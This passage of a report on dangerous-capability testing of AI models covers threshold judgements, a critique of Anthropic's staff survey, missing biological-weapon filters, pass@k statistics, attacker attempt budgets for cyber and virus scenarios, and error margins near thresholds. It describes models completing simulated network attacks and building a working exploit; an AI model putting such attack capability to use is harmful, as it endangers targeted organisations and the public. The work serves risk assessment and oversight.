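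OpenAI didn't announce a threshold score for any of this. It described attacks on a browser and an operating system, but the first condition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. That judgement is fairly easy to accept, because a working attack on a well-defended browser is direct evidence of the ability, and a harmless model would be very unlikely to produce one by luck. In the earlier table's terms, Astra had succeeded at a hard test.

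The finding is also more credible because it was inconvenient for OpenAI, which had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Admitting in August that the model was dangerous would have been more inconvenient, though. By September the company had prepared the safeguards it thought necessary, and it released Astra two days after the announcement.

### A survey of sixteen staff

Overall judgement is harder to defend when the conclusion is reassuring and the tests are saturated, as they were for AI research in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its AI-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

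METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that survey. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had unanimous support for a conclusion that none of them held. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

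Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contated those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the other 11, whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that people may feel pushed towards a lower answer in conversation. The survey could have had a similar effect, since it introduced the key question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its own trials with software developers, that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

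METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May and recommends the original, which assessed Anthropic's report as it then stood. The original also criticises Anthropic for reporting that no participant believed the model met the threshold, when one of the five had never directly answered the question. The updated version leaves this criticism out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the problem.

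METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic was probably right, but outsiders couldn't have known that from the reasons it gave. Public use is also a poor substitute for a better survey, because it provides evidence only after release.

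METR's other main criticism would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but a model could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction. If a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might accelerate dangerously even if no researcher lost their job.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used broader evidence. Its staff had worked with the model extensively before release, and it published examples of where the model fell short of a competent researcher. It also compared the model's overall ability with the recent trend, checked internal measures of how fast its research was moving, and had METR test the model. It again found the risk low but said it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests are saturated and it sees early signs that research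 may be speeding up. Many of the internal measures are secret, so outsiders can't check them.

### What a wider assessment can miss

An assessment of the whole risk should catch problems that no capability test could find, such as safeguards that don't work. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report missed a large one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reports that around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August it revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", explaining that the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

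No threshold score would have exposed the missing filters either, and Anthropic did find and publish the mistake. But the case shows that a company can write a long and careful assessment without checking the right things. A reviewer who depends on the company's own description of its safeguards would probably overlook the same problem, so GovAI's concern that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting is important.

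The current policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to The Next Web it had not done so by August. METR's review in May was a pilot. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it removed nothing. Unless the Trust requests a review, the policy obliges Anthropic to let outsiders check its reasoning only after Anthropic itself has concluded that its model crossed the threshold.

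## How many attempts should count

Testers can easily confuse the number of times they run the model on each task, usually written n, with the number of tries they assume an attacker gets. The second number is the k in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Even if testers assume an attacker gets a single try, they should run the model many times, because one run is poor evidence of how often it succeeds. They should make n as large as is practical and choose k based on the attack.

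### From n attempts to pass@k

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts at a task, and the testers want to know how an attacker with ten attempts would do. The standard method imagines drawing ten of the 20 recorded attempts at random and calculates how often the draw would include a success. If c of the n attempts succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of draws that contain only failures. Here it is C(18, 10) / C(20, 10), or about 0.24, so pass@10 is about 0.76.

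*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard formula, shows that a simpler calculation from the observed rate gives too low an answer on average. With an observed rate of 10%, that calculation is 1 − 0.9^10, which gives 0.65. Some underestimation remains even when n is more than five times k.

The shortcut's estimates are too low on average because bad luck lowers them more than good luck raises them. For example, a model with a true success rate of 10% has a true pass@10 of 65%. If many testers each ran ten attempts, about a third would see no successes, and their estimate from the shortcut would be zero. Those who saw two or three successes would get estimates only moderately above 65%, since no estimate can exceed 100%. The shortcut's estimates would average about 49%, while the standard formula's would average 65%. Using the shortcut therefore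 makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

The standard pass@k formula still needs enough attempts. With ten attempts and k = 10, it can only return 0% or 100%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that with fewer than k attempts, no formula is right on average for every success rate, so testers can't get an unbiased estimate of pass@50 from ten attempts.

The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises running one program against many test cases and treating the number of cases as n. The same mistake in cybersecurity would be to count the 32 steps of one simulated attack as 32 attempts. Resubmitting an answer within a run isn't a fresh attempt either, though it can raise the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the rate rose by between 6 and 17 percentage points from the first answer to the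 best, depending on the test. Testers can allow resubmissions if an attacker could make them too, but they should count the whole run as one attempt.

Repeated attempts also make little sense on tasks that a model can pass by guessing. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the correct answer about 94% of the time.

### Why an average hides the answer

Here are three sets of 100 tasks. In each, the model succeeds in 10% of single attempts on average.

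| How success varies between tasks | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds 10% of the time on every task | about 65 |
| It succeeds half the time on 20 tasks and never on 80 | about 20 |
| It always succeeds on 10 tasks and never on 90 | 10 |

All three models average 10%, so the average doesn't distinguish them. Testers need to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Putting the overall average into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 65% for all three models, which greatly overstates what the last two would achieve with repeated attempts.

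The model in the top row isn't necessarily the most dangerous. It is useful to an attacker who keeps trying and can recognise a success, but the model in the bottom row reliably does ten tasks for anyone on the first try. Which is worse depends on what those ten tasks are.

Real results tend to be uneven, as GPT-5's were on METR's tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of them. On a set of 22 shorter tasks, Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws, but in only 52% of attempts at evading detection. It never solved two of the 22 tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks. A single average would have hidden that weakness, which matters a great deal if the target has defenders.

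### What a run of failures rules out

If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate compatible with n failures, testers look for the value of p at which that many failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For ten failures, p is about 26%. If the true rate were any higher, ten straight failures would be less than 5% likely, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The right-hand column below shows what the highest rate not ruled out would mean for an attacker who gets ten attempts.

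| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance of success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Ten failures in testing give almost no assurance that an attacker with ten attempts will fail. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is below 10%, testers need about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker will make. Even that many failures can't make up for poor elicitation.

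#### Forecasting rare successes

Testers may be able to learn more from failures by seeing how close the model came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer to each request for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A request that seems to fail may still have a small chance of working, and the highest such chance among the requests rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

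Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works 0.0006% of the time, and the most effective of 1,000 works 0.25% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −12 and −6, so a tenfold increase in requests has halved the distance from zero. If the trend continues, the logarithm will be −3 for 10,000 requests and −1.5 for 100,000, which correspond to success rates of about 5% and 22%. (These numbers are invented, and the halving is only an example. The method estimates the trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test.)

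Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and about a third were too low. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a chatbot will keep refusing harmful requests when millions of people use it, but the method needs a probability for each harmful answer. Nobody can directly obtain a similar probability that an agent will complete a two-day network attack, because success depends on thousands of actions and on how the network responds. AISI is working on the related problem of forecasting performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones.

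### One long attempt or ten short ones

Much of the early research on repeated attempts used short programming problems, where starting over takes few tokens. When agents work on long tasks, evaluators also have to decide whether to use a given number of tokens on one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten, using the same total number of tokens. The right-hand column gives the approximate total budget at which ten attempts begin to do better than one.

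| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens before ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

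Fresh starts help most on questions that a model answers without tools. They help much less when the model works in a computer environment, where it needs many tokens to make progress and can correct itself. Newer models also gain less from fresh starts, and the three newest in the study did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Very short attempts can make a capable model look incapable. AISI finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who split 100 million tokens evenly across ten attempts would probably have seen ten failures and learned nothing about the model's chance of success in a longer attempt.

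Testers need per-task results to know whether one long attempt or many short ones would favour an attacker. AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to success on its cyber tasks, and suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would allow 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. Those attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks if every task had a 5% chance of success each time, but only 5% if the model always solved the same tasks.

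Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high for tiny budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again for huge ones, because tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a cost-conscious criminal would spend, but a poor one to what a government would spend if it wanted one particular success and didn't mind paying extra.

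### Three in ten, then six in ten

AISI estimates that its 32-step attack on a simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. (It also gives GPT-5.5 3 of 10, one more than the count that Anterola and colleagues used.)

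The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the April result and about 26% to 88% for the May result. These intervals overlap so much that the completions alone don't show that the newer version is better. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, two groups of ten would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI would need around 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

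There is also evidence of improvement from a second simulated network, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished before. Partial progress also helps in comparing models. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the 32-step attack in ten attempts, which by itself would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. But it averaged 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April.

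The wide intervals around the single-attempt rate matter less when an attacker has several attempts. Even at 7%, the bottom of the April interval, ten attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one completion. At 26%, the bottom of the May interval, the chance would be 95%. So the April result was already enough to show that a persistent attacker had a serious chance against this network.

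The ten attempts were all on one network, so they show how much the model's results vary from run to run but don't show how its success would vary between networks. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start, had nobody defending it, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

### Two Erdős problems or five

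A mathematics test gives a harmless example of how much the rules for attempts affect a score. The research organisation Epoch AI built the test from 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Under the official rules, each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none.

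Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the official run cost roughly $20,000. After many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups, five problems had been solved at least once. Reaching five solutions cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
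| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300. If Epoch had counted only successes within the official limit, the total across all attempts would still have been just two solved problems. So the larger budgets seem to have mattered more than the number of attempts, although solving two of the extra problems also took some luck.

Problem 1 shows how arbitrary the cutoff can be. Astra solved the problem during the official run, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software metered its spending at an older model's lower prices and let it continue past the limit. Epoch later recalculated the cost of the solution as $405, which was over the limit, and did not count it. The run therefore produced two or three solutions, depending on whether Problem 1 is included. Astra had also planned around a display that overstated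 its remaining budget, and might have worked differently with the correct figure.

The results are also very uneven. Astra solved two problems every time but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. These failures are weak evidence that any particular one of the 56 is beyond it, because it had only two to five attempts at each, and even five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

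By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. More attempts can't explain all of the increase, since others may have used different models and methods. Still, a score of 3% from one attempt at each problem was a poor guide to how many problems others would solve within two months.

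Epoch keeps the official score separate and publishes the other attempts with their costs. Developers could do the same for dangerous capabilities. If they shared the number of attempts and successes for each task, at least with outside reviewers, anyone with that data could calculate pass@k for an attacker who can make more or fewer attempts.

### What should set k

The evidence points to four considerations.

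Extra attempts help only an attacker who can recognise a success. The number of attempts counted, k, should therefore be the number of results the attacker can check, which may be far lower than the number the model can generate.

An attacker can make only as many attempts (k) as their money and time allow. The cost of each attempt includes the tokens and everything needed to try the result, such as laboratory materials.

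**Whether failure ends the plan.** Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the plan, for instance because a defender notices. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 30%, an attacker who keeps trying until a success or a fatal failure succeeds about 81% of the time when one failure in ten is fatal, 46% when half are, and 30% when all are. The 46% is a little less than the chance of at least one success in two attempts when no failure is fatal.

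When each success does separate harm, it is better to set k to the number of attempts one attacker would make, and to lower the threshold score when there are many attackers. Multiplying k by the number of attackers would make almost any model with a success rate above zero look dangerous. For example, if 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. The formula for expected harm that Anterola and colleagues use already includes the number of attempts, so it needs the single-attempt success rate. Putting pass@10 into it would count the extra attempts twice, unless the developer also counted attackers instead of attempts.

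Pooling everyone's attempts makes sense when others can use one person's success. For example, Irregular reports that Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack. Someone has to find such a flaw only once, and can then use it against many targets or sell it.

A developer would do better to base its decision on the most capable attacker its safeguards are meant to stop, and report a larger k alongside as an early warning. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks more consistently on every test they analysed except HealthBench, so what one model does once in ten attempts its successor may do most of the time. People who want to know the most a model can do may object that testers should always choose a large k, because nobody knows in advance who will attack. But raising k without raising the threshold score also produces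 more false alarms.

#### A criminal attacking a company network

Suppose a criminal already has a foothold in a small company's unmonitored network. The criminal can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt costs only the tokens it used. AISI's runs on shorter cyber tasks cost less than $60 each at a limit of 50 million tokens. If an attempt on a whole network cost a similar amount, say $50, a criminal with $1,000 could make 20 attempts, so k should be about 20. Even a model with a 7% success rate would then have about a 75% chance of completing the attack at least once.

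To show that this criminal's chance was below 10%, testers would need about 570 failed attempts in a row. At $50 each, the attempts would cost around $28,000, which a leading developer can easily afford.

k should be much smaller when defenders are monitoring the network. If they catch half of all failed attempts, a spy who needs to break into one particular company effectively has about two tries. A criminal who will rob any company can move on to another, so k should stay higher. Testers could estimate how often failed attempts get caught by adding defenders to the simulation, which AISI plans to do.

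#### A novice growing a virus

Suppose a novice asks a model for a laboratory protocol, and one answer in ten would work if a skilled person followed it. Ten requests are easy to make and would produce at least one workable protocol about 65% of the time. But the novice can't identify it by reading the answers, and testing each one may take weeks and use up scarce materials. If the novice has time and materials for two tries, k, the number of attempts counted, should be 2, which gives a 19% chance of trying a workable protocol. The chance of growing the virus would be lower, because a novice also makes mistakes in the lab.

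Limited evidence from medicine suggests how much the ability to choose among answers matters. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs by the first or last answer instead of the best, success fell on most of their tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. However, a small pilot suggested that a language model could pick out good answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some tests. A novice could use AI in the same way, so before settling on a k of 1 or 2, testers should check whether AI help makes novices more likely to choose a workable protocol.

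A well-equipped team would have a much larger k for the parts of the work it can screen. The researchers who made new bacteriophages tested nearly 300 candidate genomes, so a test of that ability should credit a similar team with hundreds of attempts at design, but not with hundreds of attempts at a step that uses up its only sample.

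## What to do with a score close to the threshold

After deciding how many attempts count, testers have to decide what a score near the threshold means. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a model scores 0.76. Whether 0.04 is a safe distance depends on how much the score would change if the testers repeated the test with other tasks, other attempts, another grader or newer software.

### Where the error comes from

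A test contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool. If the model gets one attempt at each of n tasks and passes a share p of them:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

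For a score of 0.76, the standard error is about 0.06 with 50 tasks, 0.03 with 200 and 0.015 with 800, so testers need four times as many tasks to halve it. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. With 200 tasks it runs from 0.70 to 0.82, which includes the threshold.

More attempts at the same tasks also reduce the standard error, but only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. One-third of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the choice of tasks and two-thirds from the model's inconsistency between attempts. A second attempt at every task reduces the variance by a third, and four attempts halve it. Further attempts can't bring the standard error below about 58% of its original size, because they don't reduce the variance from the choice of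 tasks. Fifty tasks with eight attempts each therefore give a less precise score than 400 tasks with one attempt each.

Whether the choice of tasks should count as error depends on what the testers want to know. AI 800-3, from the US standards institute NIST, separates two measures. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A threshold for dangerous capabilities nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since no attacker will face exactly the tasks in the test.

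#### Related tasks

Tasks often come in groups, such as five questions about one laboratory protocol. A model that misunderstands the protocol may fail all five, so they carry less information than five unrelated questions. Miller's correction compares every pair of tasks within a group. If both scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the standard error grows:

corrected error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

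Here SE is the uncorrected standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error for a real model. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

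*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values, cites a shortcut from survey research that is useful for planning. If groups contain m tasks on average and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 scenarios with five tasks each, and the correlation between tasks in the same scenario is 0.5. The variance triples, so the standard error rises from 0.03 to about 0.052, as if the test had only 67 independent tasks. Even 0.052 may be too low, because *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard corrections tend to understate the error, and this test has only 40.

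#### Graders and test software

Many tests use another AI model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that truly succeeds 83.5% of the time would then score:

0.835 × 0.90 + 0.165 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76

If the grader rejects valid answers, a score can fall below the threshold although the model's true success rate is above it. Adding more tasks would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises testers to check the grader against people on a sample of answers and correct for its mistakes. Anthropic says the grading of its DNA-screening test may err in both directions, rejecting some valid approaches and passing some designs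 that would not produce a working virus.

The software that runs a test can also change a model's score. When Anthropic updated its image-based virology questions to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 0.04 and Claude Mythos 5's rose by 0.03. Some of this may be chance. But because the scores moved in opposite directions, Anthropic couldn't convert old results to the new version by adding a fixed amount. A threshold score applies to a particular version of a test, so a developer that updates the software should run an older model on both versions before relying on the old threshold.

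#### Very small tests

The standard formula is unreliable when a test has few tasks. If a model passes 10 tasks out of 10, the formula gives an error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would also pass all 10 about 6% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Most dangerous-capability tests are smaller than that. The paper proposes Bayesian methods instead, including one that allows for groups of related questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated tests with AI graders and found that false findings are hardest to control at around 15 items, unless testers accept a lower chance of detecting real differences.

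Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST opened AI 800-2, a draft on running and reporting automated tests, to public comment until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network's document tells testers to check whether they have enough items to detect what they are looking for, but interpreting results is outside its scope, so it gives no rule for a developer with a score of 0.76 and a threshold of 0.80.

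### Three rules for the same score

Suppose the standard error is 0.03, after any correction for related tasks. The developer could follow any of three rules.

A plain comparison asks only whether 0.76 is less than 0.80. It is, so the developer treats the model as below the threshold.

A rule that demands ruling out asks whether the testers can be 95% confident that the true score is below 0.80. They add 1.645 standard errors to the score, which gives a one-sided upper bound:

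0.76 + 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.81

Since the upper bound is above 0.80, the developer has not ruled out that the model crosses the threshold, and treats it as above the threshold. The score would have had to be about 0.75 or lower to rule this out.

A rule can instead require proof that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer then adds safeguards only if the testers are 95% confident that the true score is above 0.80, which takes a measured score of about 0.85.

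The last two columns of this table show how often each rule would give the wrong result for two models with true scores close to the threshold, 0.82 and 0.78.

| Rule | Decision at 0.76 | Misses the model at 0.82 | Flags the model at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | Treat as below | 25% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Ruling out | Treat as above | 1% | 84% |
| Proof of crossing | Treat as below | 84% | 1% |

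Simply comparing the score with the threshold makes a missed danger and a false alarm equally likely only for models equally far from the threshold. If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, this rule is too lenient. It also doesn't show how uncertain the score is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below a limit of 0.25. The example gives no standard error. If it were 0.05, the upper bound would be 0.26 and the organisation could not rule out that the system exceeds its limit.

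The two rules also give developers different incentives. Suppose a developer uses only 50 tasks, which doubles the standard error to 0.06. Under proof of crossing, a model now has to score about 0.90 to trigger safeguards, so a worse test helps the developer avoid them. Under ruling out, the model has to score about 0.70 or less to avoid safeguards, so the developer has a reason to pay for more tasks. This incentive is probably the best argument for ruling out, because outsiders can rarely check whether a developer tried hard to build a good test.

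Running more tasks will often settle whether a model that scored just below the threshold has crossed it. If the score stayed at 0.76, about 310 tasks would be enough to rule out a crossing, compared with the 200 in the original test. A score of 0.79 would require about 4,500 tasks, and adding the safeguards is usually less work than running that many.

METR's 2024 protocol includes a version of the ruling-out rule. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, testers must either rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold or treat the model as above it. They must also correct for stopping early, since someone who keeps testing until they get a good result will eventually get one by luck. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. If that error makes up two-thirds of the variance, as in Miller's example, two full runs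 would bring the upper bound down to almost exactly 0.80, and a third would bring it just below, before the correction for early stopping.

METR doesn't think the 95% confidence level is the most important number in the decision. A model that is above the threshold but scores below it by chance is probably only just above it, and there is more uncertainty about whether the threshold is in the right place. METR does say that much higher confidence may be appropriate for capabilities with a high chance of leading to catastrophe.

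### Exams that face the same problem

Examiners have long attached a standard error of measurement to each candidate's score. This is the typical difference between candidates' scores and what they would get if the exam measured their ability perfectly. Most boards still just compare the score with the pass mark, so a candidate one point short fails.

The US National Board for Respiratory Care explains the error to candidates who have failed. Its adult critical care exam has a pass mark of 102 correct answers. NBRC's *Accuracy of a Testing Result* multiplies an example standard error of 5.01 by 2.58 to get a 99% margin of 13 points. The board suggests that only candidates who scored 89 or more, which is within that margin, should consider a quick second attempt after a little extra study, and that those with lower scores should prepare for longer.

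The margin changes the advice but not the result. A candidate who scores 101 still fails, which is the safe choice when the score is in doubt. A developer that copied the board's method and released any model just short of the threshold could release a dangerous one.

The licensing exam for nurses in the United States, the NCLEX, goes further and makes measurement error part of the decision. After each answer, a computer estimates the candidate's ability and picks a next question that is neither too easy nor too hard to be informative. Under the format introduced in 2023, candidates answer at least 85 questions and at most 150. After the minimum, the exam ends as soon as the candidate's ability can be placed above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence, so borderline candidates answer more questions. If the result is still uncertain at the maximum, the exam simply compares the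 final estimate with the standard.

Testers of AI models could adopt most of this procedure. They could start with 100 tasks, stop if the result was clear, and continue to 400 if it wasn't, with limits that allow for the repeated checks. But if the result is still unclear after 400 tasks, they should treat the model as above the threshold. The method also needs a large bank of tasks whose difficulty is already known. The nursing exam has one, but Anthropic's long virology assessment has only two tasks, each of which took specialists considerable work to design.

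### Guard bands in the laboratory

A laboratory that checks products against a legal limit faces a problem similar to that of a dangerous-capability test, because in both a high reading signals danger. Suppose the limit for a contaminant in water is 10 units and a sample measures 9.6, with a 95% uncertainty of 0.8 in either direction. The true level could be over the limit even though the reading is under it.

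Many laboratories deal with this by using a guard band, a margin just below the limit in which they don't accept a result as safe. With a limit of 10 and a guard band of 0.8, the laboratory accepts only samples that measure 9.2 or less. A sample whose true value is exactly at the limit would then pass no more than about 2.5% of the time, compared with about half the time without a guard band. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a product compliant to document its decision rule and consider the risk of a wrong decision, but it doesn't set a single width for the guard band.

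In the AI example, a 95% uncertainty of about 0.06 would put the acceptance limit at 0.74. Guard bands and ruling out are the same idea, but this limit is slightly stricter than the 0.75 from the one-sided rule because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the threshold instead of 5%.

The band can also go on the other side of the limit. German police subtract at least 3 km/h from a measured speed before they fine a driver, because the state has to show that the driver broke the law. People who want proof that a model has crossed the threshold before its developer restricts it are in effect treating the model like the driver. That standard makes sense for a punishment, but safeguards are a precaution, and the people they protect have not agreed to carry the risk of a faulty measurement.

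### Results near the line

Mythos 5.1's two virology scores were 0.81 and 0.87, against a threshold score of 0.80. How to interpret them depends on their standard error, which Anthropic's discussion of the results does not give. If the standard error were 0.03, the higher score would be enough to prove that the model had crossed the threshold and the lower one would not, but neither would rule out a crossing. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, which is also the decision that would follow from a rule of assuming a crossing unless the scores rule it out.

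Anthropic does give an interval for Mythos 5.1 on its index of general ability. The estimate is about 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. That is a width of 11 points, or about eight months of progress at the earlier trend of 16 points a year. The interval matters because proposals for a threshold on AI research depend on how fast such scores rise. The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview worked out at 2.7 times the earlier trend. If those two scores were as uncertain as this one and their errors were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4 times the trend. It would rule out the fivefold acceleration in the shared proposal, but it could not show whether progress had doubled, which is the rate in Anthropic's own policy. (The errors are probably related, since the models took many of the same tests, so the real range may be narrower.)

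Many more attempts would not have changed Anthropic's verdict of "inconclusive" in the influence-campaign test, because random error was not the problem. Over eight attempts at the hardest level, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 on a voter-suppression campaign and 28.5 on one meant to deepen political divisions, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5. The scores were already near the ceiling, and the threshold partly concerns whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last.

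A developer with an inconclusive result still has to treat the model as either above or below the threshold. Anthropic erred on the side of caution in biology. For influence campaigns, it left the classification open while it worked on a better test and stronger safeguards. The finished model refused these tasks, so settling the classification is less urgent, but a policy would still be clearer if it specified in advance which safeguards apply while a result is inconclusive.

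#### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections as a provisional precaution because, in its words, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

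Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the evidence behind that decision and found it weak. Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public biology tests. Many of the other tests came with so little detail that outsiders couldn't tell what they measured. In one trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. This may make sense if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic had not published it. The tests also provided little evidence about hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment, which sceptics regard as the main obstacles.

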